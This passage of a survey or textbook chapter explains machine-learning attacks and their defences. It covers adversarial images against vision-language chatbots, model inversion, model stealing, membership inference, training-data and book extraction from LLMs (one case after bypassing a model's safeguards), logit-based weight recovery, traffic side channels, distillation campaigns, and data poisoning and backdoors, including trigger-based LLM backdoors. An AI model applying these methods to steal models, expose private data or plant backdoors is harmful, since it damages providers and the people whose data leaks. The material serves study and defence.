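All three records use MeanSparse. Part of the gap on normal images comes from comparing different architectures. With architectures matched as closely as possible, robust models scored lower on normal images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the matches use similar architectures rather than identical ones.

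The newest model in the comparison is from 2024, and the leaderboard omits some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) trained a very large image model on web-scale data and reached 71.0% on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record.

Larger networks and more training data may not be enough to stop adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. The curves level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

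They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also be about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require agreeing with wrong labels, and networks are about 15 points behind people rather than the 25 points that separate them from a perfect score. The human study was small, so the 90% is a rough figure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers and found that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do.

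All these scores also rely on a single way of measuring the change to an input. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with limits on the largest single change, the straight-line distance and the sum of all changes. It found worst-case failures that the leaderboard's usual measure had missed.

### Models that read both images and text

Most chatbots can now read images. A component called a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes along with the vectors for the text. An attacker can alter an image so that its vectors resemble those of a completely different picture, and the language model then describes the wrong scene fluently. (An image can also carry readable instructions, which is a form of prompt injection and works differently.)

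The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so attackers build the image using open encoders and rely on the attack transferring to the commercial model. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Transfer works best when the attacker's encoder is similar to the target's, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026).

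Newer models are still vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. In another example, they describe elephants instead of a pizza. The researchers submitted the images through the companies' normal web pages, so whatever filtering the services apply did not stop them. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack fails.

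*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports how often an existing transfer attack fooled smaller commercial models that had to judge whether an altered image and caption matched. The attack succeeded 69.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.6% against GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 32.9% against GPT-5 Nano and 47.4% against GPT-5 Mini. The GPT-5 models may be more robust in general, or they may just be less similar to the open model the researchers used to build the images.

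Differences between open models are even larger. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an image of a military tank that Granite-Vision-3.2-2B identified as an ambulance after each value was changed by at most 0.05. When the researchers chose the false description in advance, they succeeded more than 45% of the time on that model with larger changes, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. They call Phi an outlier and do not know why it resisted, so hidden gradients could again be the reason.

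Adversarial training is also possible for vision-language models. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it twice, first while training the vision encoder to match images with captions and again while training the combined model to follow instructions about images. To limit computation, the second stage uses attacks of only three or five steps.

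## Learning from the output: copied models and exposed training data from 2015

By 2015, companies such as Google, Amazon and BigML were selling machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer or other people could then pay to query the model. Most services returned both an answer and a probability for each possible answer. Between October 2015 and October 2016, three groups of researchers used those probabilities to reconstruct faces, copy models and work out whose records a model had been trained on.

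### What a score gives away

In the small network with two inputs and two hidden units, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities equals the margin zA − zB. While both hidden units are active, the margin is 2.5·x1 − 4·x2. An outsider who knows the form of this expression but not its two coefficients can find them with two queries. The probabilities at (1.0, 0.5) give a margin of 0.5, and those at (1.0, 0.6) give 0.1. Raising x2 by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.4, so the coefficient of x2 is −4. Substituting this into the first result gives 2.5 as the coefficient of x1.

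If the network returns only "A" or "B", the outsider has to search for the boundary between them. With x1 fixed at 1, the answer changes when x2 passes 0.625. The outsider can locate this point to within about 0.001 with ten queries, each halving the remaining range. The boundary gives the ratio of the coefficients but not their size, because 5·x1 − 8·x2 has the same boundary. Hiding the scores makes the attack slower and its result less complete, but does not prevent it.

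### Reconstructing a face from a name

Model inversion uses a model's output to infer private facts about people. An early version from 2014 attacked a model that suggested doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of their medical details, tried each possible value of a genetic marker, and kept the value that fitted best. This is practical only when there are few values to try, so it is impractical for reconstructing a photograph of a face, since even a small one has about 10,000 pixels.

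In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradient descent instead. They minimised

c(x) = 1 − f(x)

where f(x) is the probability that image x shows a chosen person. Starting from a blank image, they repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that lowered c. The slopes are of the same kind as in an adversarial attack, but here they lead towards a label from nothing.

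The researchers tested three networks trained on photographs of 40 people, and asked online workers to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layer, the workers were right 75% of the time. They were right less often for the two deeper networks, but still at least twice as often as they would have been by guessing. With access to the weights, a reconstruction took between 1.4 seconds and about 21 minutes. With queries alone, it took about a minute for the simplest network and would have taken 50 to 80 days for the others.

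The researchers also attacked decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys and hosted by BigML. The downloadable trees listed how many respondents had followed each path. Using these counts, the attack identified people who had admitted to infidelity or to watching pornography. It produced no false positives but missed many of these people. It was much less precise for people outside the training data, so taking part in the survey had increased respondents' exposure.

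A reconstructed face is an image that the model strongly associates with a name, not a recovered photograph. The two looked alike in this experiment because each class contained pictures of only one person. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) describes earlier attempts on neural networks as failing to produce convincing images. Its method first trains an image generator on public data, then searches only among images that the generator can produce. This worked on deep networks, but some of the realistic detail in the resulting images may come from faces in the public data.

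### Solving for the weights

A year later, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to copy whole models. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which amounts to a network with two answers and no hidden layer. Its probability p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

so every query gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries recover it exactly, however much data went into training it. The researchers needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113.

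A hidden layer makes the equations nonlinear, so the researchers trained a copy to reproduce the target's scores. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. They also trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and copied them from outside, and these copies matched the originals on every input tested. Copying an Amazon model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

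Copying small networks without scores took about 108,200 queries on average and gave 99.2% agreement, compared with about 5,410 queries and over 99.9% agreement when scores were available. A copy also reduces the number of queries needed for other attacks. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the face classifier directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the classifier with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces on their own computer.

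Later attacks recovered deeper ReLU networks almost exactly by finding the inputs at which the output's slope changes abruptly, which happens when a hidden unit switches on or off. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Shamir and colleagues applied this to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. A step that had previously required a search through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. These methods need precise scores and inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. Language models take in tokens, use other activation functions and contain attention, and nobody has extended the methods to a commercial language model.

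### Was this record used in training?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to be more confident, and more often right, about examples they were trained on.

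In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a model's scores whether a record was in the model's training data. They first trained a set of "shadow models" on data resembling the target's, so they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on. They labelled the shadow models' scores "in" for those records and "out" for others, and trained the classifier on the labelled scores. They then gave the classifier the target's scores for the record in question.

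The main targets were models trained on 10,000 shopping records to sort customers into 100 types. Half of the records used to test the attack came from the target model's training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. It was still 90% against Google when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data, and it exceeded 70% for a model trained on Texas hospital records.

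Overfitting explains much of this success. Google's shopping model was right on 99.9% of its training records but only about 66% of new ones. The attack was also more precise when the shopping model had more classes. Of the records it called members, 50.5% really were members for a model with two classes, compared with 93.5% for the model with 100. The attack did little better than guessing against classifiers of handwritten digits and incomes, which performed almost as well on new data as on their training data. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reported that deep models often give similar scores to all the examples they classify correctly, so attacks based on scores have either many false alarms or low accuracy.

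### Coarser scores and private training

Rounding a model's scores is the simplest defence, but how well it works depends on the attack. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded a face classifier's scores to the nearest 0.05, their query-based attack no longer produced a recognisable face. Rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop the model-copying attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Even with scores rounded to two decimals, their attack performed much better than the version that used only the model's answers, without scores.

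Shokri and colleagues measured several defences against membership inference on networks they had trained themselves. The table gives the networks' accuracy on new records and the attack's accuracy. Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which reduces overfitting.

| Defence | Shopping model | Attack on it | Hospital model | Attack on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
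| Scores rounded to one decimal | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Answer only, no scores | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Moderate regularisation made both models better and safer. Strong regularisation made the attack almost no better than guessing, but it ruined the hospital model. Returning answers without confidence scores also hurts customers who need those scores, and attackers can partly make up for the missing information. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) did this by altering a record slightly and checking whether the answer changed, because answers for training records tend to be more stable.

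Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record. A training procedure has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where δ is a very small number. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can become at most 52.5% sure of it when ε is 0.1, and 88% sure when ε is 2. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each example on the gradient and adding random noise at every training step.

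The noise makes the model less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is a language model with a billion parameters and an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google estimated that models trained this way are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the weights from being copied. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The program is perfectly private, but anyone can copy the resulting model with a few queries.

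### Membership and memorised text in language models

Membership inference has been much less successful on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. Developers train these models on huge datasets and pass over each text only a few times, so a single document has little effect on the model. It is also unclear what should count as a member, because an article outside the training data may share many sentences with one inside it.

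Flawed tests made some attacks look better than they were. Researchers often didn't know which texts a model was trained on, so they treated older texts as members of the training data and texts published after the model's release as non-members. *SoK* (2024), a review of this research, examined six such datasets and found that a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart by their words, without using the model.

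*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better attack would help. It used LiRA, which compares the target's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with that text and some without. LiRA beat guessing against models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) reported more success from combining weak signals across many paragraphs or documents. This approach is more useful for a publisher checking whether a developer used its archive than for finding out about one person's record.

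Even when average results are weak, some texts are at risk because models memorise some passages word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated hundreds of thousands of passages with OpenAI's GPT-2. They looked for passages that were suspiciously predictable for the model, for example much more predictable than for a smaller model. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were copies of training text, and some contained people's names and contact details.

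Developers later trained chat models to answer questions politely instead of continuing any text they receive. This training made memorised text harder to see but did not remove it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT abandon its chat style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. They collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200.

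Language models can also reproduce long works from their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without bypassing their safeguards. It recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing that model's safeguards. It recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Famous novels appear on the web in many copies and quotations, so these figures are weak evidence of how much could be extracted from a document that appears only once. Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation. Output filters can block long exact matches, but they also block some legitimate quotation and miss near copies.

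### Recovering a commercial model's output layer

In 2024, researchers recovered actual weights from commercial language models for the first time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked backwards from the logits z, which are the product of the output matrix W and the final hidden state g:

z = W·g

z holds many more numbers than the h numbers in g, so most of the logits are redundant. Suppose the small network had a third answer, C, with the score zC = h1 + h2. Then zC would equal 0.6·zA + 0.2·zB for every input. An outsider who collected the three scores for several inputs would notice that the third could always be calculated from the other two, and could conclude that the last hidden layer has only two units.

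For a language model, the attacker sends n different prompts, with n larger than h, and places the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q. If the columns of G are the corresponding hidden states, then

Q = W·G

W has h columns, so the rank of Q, the number of independent directions among its columns, cannot exceed h, and it equals h if the prompts are varied enough. The attacker measures the rank with singular value decomposition, which writes Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much of Q lies along each direction. In exact arithmetic, only h singular values would be above zero. Rounding errors make the rest tiny instead of zero, so the attacker estimates h by finding where the values drop suddenly. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden width is 2,048, the largest drop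 gave an estimate of 2,047.

The same decomposition reveals W. Keep only the h large singular values and multiply both expressions for Q by V:

U·Σ = Q·V = W·(G·V)

The attacker can compute U·Σ, which equals W·M, where M is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. More queries cannot determine M. Because M and M⁻¹ cancel, a model with output matrix W·M and hidden states M⁻¹·g would give exactly the same logits.

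No commercial service returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, next to a fixed reference token. If B is the added bias, then

zi − zref = (log-probability of i) − (log-probability of the reference) − B

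Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit relative to the reference, which is enough.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models. They found a hidden width of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, which OpenAI confirmed. They recovered both models' output matrices, up to the unknown factor, for $4 and $12 respectively. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo but did not publish them, at OpenAI's request. They did not extract the matrices of these two versions, but estimated that doing so would cost under $2,000 for the "instruct" version and about $8,000 for the chat version.

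The output matrix is a small part of a model, holding about 525 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the next layer, because the simple algebra fails at the nonlinear functions below the output layer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness independently and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of GPT-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also showed that the directions the logits occupy identify a model, so customers could detect when a provider had replaced it without telling them.

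After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Each fix has a downside for customers. Removing the bias setting would disable methods for steering a model's wording. Forbidding its use together with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive, but an attacker can still find the logits by adjusting biases until a different token ranks first. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to everyone. Limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt would require the provider to track prompts across all customers, which creates a privacy risk.

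### The size and timing of streamed answers

Chatbots usually send their answers a token or a few at a time, so that users can start reading at once. Encryption hides the text, but someone watching the network can still see the size of each packet and when it arrives. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' answers and correctly inferred the topic of 55%.

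Timing also leaks information. Some services have a small model propose several tokens and a large model check them together, so predictable text arrives faster. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these timing differences to recognise the topics of conversations on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages.

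In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers that combined the size and timing of encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models to recognise conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering. For many of the models, the classifiers found 5 to 20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms in a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every sensitive one. The eavesdropper learns only the topic, but that could still endanger someone whose government monitors the network.

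Several providers responded by adding random padding to their packets. Padding uses extra bandwidth, and sending tokens in batches makes the answer appear less smoothly. McDonald and Bar Or found that these measures reduced the leak without fully removing it. (Recovering a prompt from hidden states or a cache is a separate attack that needs access to the machine or a shared service.)

### Copying a model by training on its answers

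An attacker can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities are especially useful for training, but its written answers also work. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but most large providers forbid customers, in their terms, from using the answers to build a competing model.

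Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it reported that the companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

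The requests concentrated on coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. Others had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but did not publish the underlying records.

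None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, connected it to a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. AI companies have themselves trained on material without its owners' consent, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic also has a stake in the policy debate, because it argued in its post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

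It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved from training on them. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a much stronger claim in a joint US cybersecurity advisory on industrial-scale distillation. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

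Parts of that advisory are imprecise. It states that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which by then blamed seven Chinese labs, had measured distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Other evidence suggests that the practice is widespread. A Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

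### Account limits, detection and government action

Rate limits work poorly against an attacker with many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many paying customers.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and thousands of variations on one prompt. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Legitimate companies can behave the same way, and detection requires providers to monitor customers' prompts more closely. Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which also burdens honest applicants in those groups.

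Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably began hiding Gemini's because it feared distillation. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking how the model reached an answer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a function that stops users from editing the conversation history to extract reasoning. The agencies' advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Customers who are wrongly suspected would then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

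Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. China had threatened countermeasures in September if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Moonshot evidently still depends heavily on computing power, whatever it gained from distillation.

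Better account checks may also lead companies to buy conversations that other people have already had with a model, instead of querying it themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct campaigns fairly easy to stop but sees no simple way to prevent such purchases.

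## Corrupting the training data: poisoning and backdoors from 2017

In the small network with two inputs and two hidden units, a single training step on a falsely labelled example reversed the answer. Real training sets are far larger, and an attacker can usually add only a little to them. Much of the research on poisoning therefore concerns how few planted examples are enough and how an attacker can hide them from the developer.

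The best-known forerunner attacked support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier before deep networks took over. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, so a few training points near the boundary determine where it lies. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, exploited this with one planted point. They copied an example from one class, gave it the other class's label, and looked for the position xc that would do the most damage by maximising

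L(xc) = the sum, over a set of validation examples, of max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here y is +1 or −1, depending on the correct class, and f(x) is the classifier's score after training on data that includes xc. Unlike the fixed model that an adversarial example has to fool, f changes whenever xc moves. The researchers therefore moved the point a short way uphill, recomputed the classifier, and repeated.

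Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In their example runs, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker had to know the training data, which the researchers concede is generally unrealistic. One image in 100 is also a large share by later standards. The damage was easy to see because the classifier became less accurate overall.

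### How BadNets planted a trigger

A backdoor avoids that last problem. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this check but give wrong answers whenever a secret trigger appears.

Their first trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits, where normal images are always dark. They copied a random selection of the training images, added the trigger to the copies and gave them false labels. Then they trained the network on the copies and the original images together in the ordinary way, although they sometimes had to adjust the step size or batch size.

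Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the test images, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a more complicated version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit, so it read a 3 as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of images, and the error rate on clean images fell from 0.50% to 0.48%. The attack still succeeded when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training data.

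A small addition to the two-input network shows why clean accuracy hardly changes. Suppose there is a third input, x3, which is 0 in every normal example and 1 when the trigger is present. It feeds a third hidden unit, which affects only the score for B:

h3 = ReLU(x3)
zB = −h1 + 2·h2 + 3·h3

Without the trigger, the input (1.0, 0.5) still gives scores of 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so A has a probability of 0.62. With the trigger, zB rises to 4.5 and B has a probability of 0.92. Tests on clean inputs cannot reveal the backdoor, because h3 is zero for all of them.

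Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor either. Because h3 is always zero on clean data, the slope for its output weight is also zero, and the weight stays at 3. Real networks rarely separate these functions so completely, and a unit that responds to the trigger may also help process ordinary inputs.

Gu and colleagues did find something similar in their networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) had become dedicated trigger detectors. A second network, which found and classified American road signs, had no such filters in its first layer. The researchers think this is partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers. Three groups of units in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

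The triggers for road signs were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each trigger caused the network to classify more than 90% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. However, the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

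### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looks through the training data for a BadNets attack can find stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. In 2018, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed this clue. Their attacker wants the finished network to misclassify one particular image, the target t, and cannot alter that image. The attacker takes a base image b from another class and changes it slightly to make a poison image p:

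p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

f(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer, which the researchers call feature space. The first term pulls the poison's hidden state towards the target's. The second keeps the picture looking like the base, and β sets the balance between them. If the target is an aeroplane and the base is a frog, a person sees a frog and labels it correctly, but its hidden state is that of the aeroplane. To get the frog right, training moves the boundary between the classes, and the aeroplane ends up on the frog side as well.

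Collisions of this kind exist even in the two-input network. The inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7) both produce the hidden state (0, 1.0), so any output layer gives them the same output. If a developer keeps the hidden layer and trains a new output layer to classify (0.6, 0.7) as an A, the network will also classify (0.2, 0.9) as an A.

Developers often adapt a large public network to a new task by retraining only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues did this with InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, to distinguish dogs from fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test images by adding one poison image to 1,800 clean training images, and succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Part of the reason the attack always worked is that the new layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison image as well.

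Retraining all the layers makes the attack much harder. When the researchers tried one poison frog on a small CIFAR-10 network, the early layers learned to separate the frog from the aeroplane and the collision disappeared. To get around this, they made 50 poison images from different bases and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

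The attacker also has to know the network's weights to compute f, but not the rest of the training data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) covers the case where the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. Two networks represent the same picture differently, so a collision in one may not occur in the other. The attacker therefore measures the distance to the target in several known networks at once and scales the distances so that no single network dominates.

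### Getting poison into public datasets

Most of this work assumed that an attacker could get data into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for datasets collected from the web and found two ways an attacker could do it.

The first attack uses expired domain names. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after somebody compiled the list. If a site's domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the dataset and those who download it see different pictures.

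They looked up every domain in a set of public datasets and priced the ones for sale. The last column gives a lower bound on what $1,000 would buy.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
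| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. Older datasets have more expired domains, but COYO-700M already had some on the day it was released because collecting it had taken nearly a year. The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

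The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that already suited an attack. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures to text. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

The second method targets Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Using this and records of how long past reversions took, the researchers estimated that well-timed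 edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the median was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and their estimate does not account for the blocks and rate limits that a large campaign would face.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. They found one candidate, which belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

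### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that a few hundred documents were enough to poison a language model, whatever its size. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for the study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers had usually described poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

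The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure in a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

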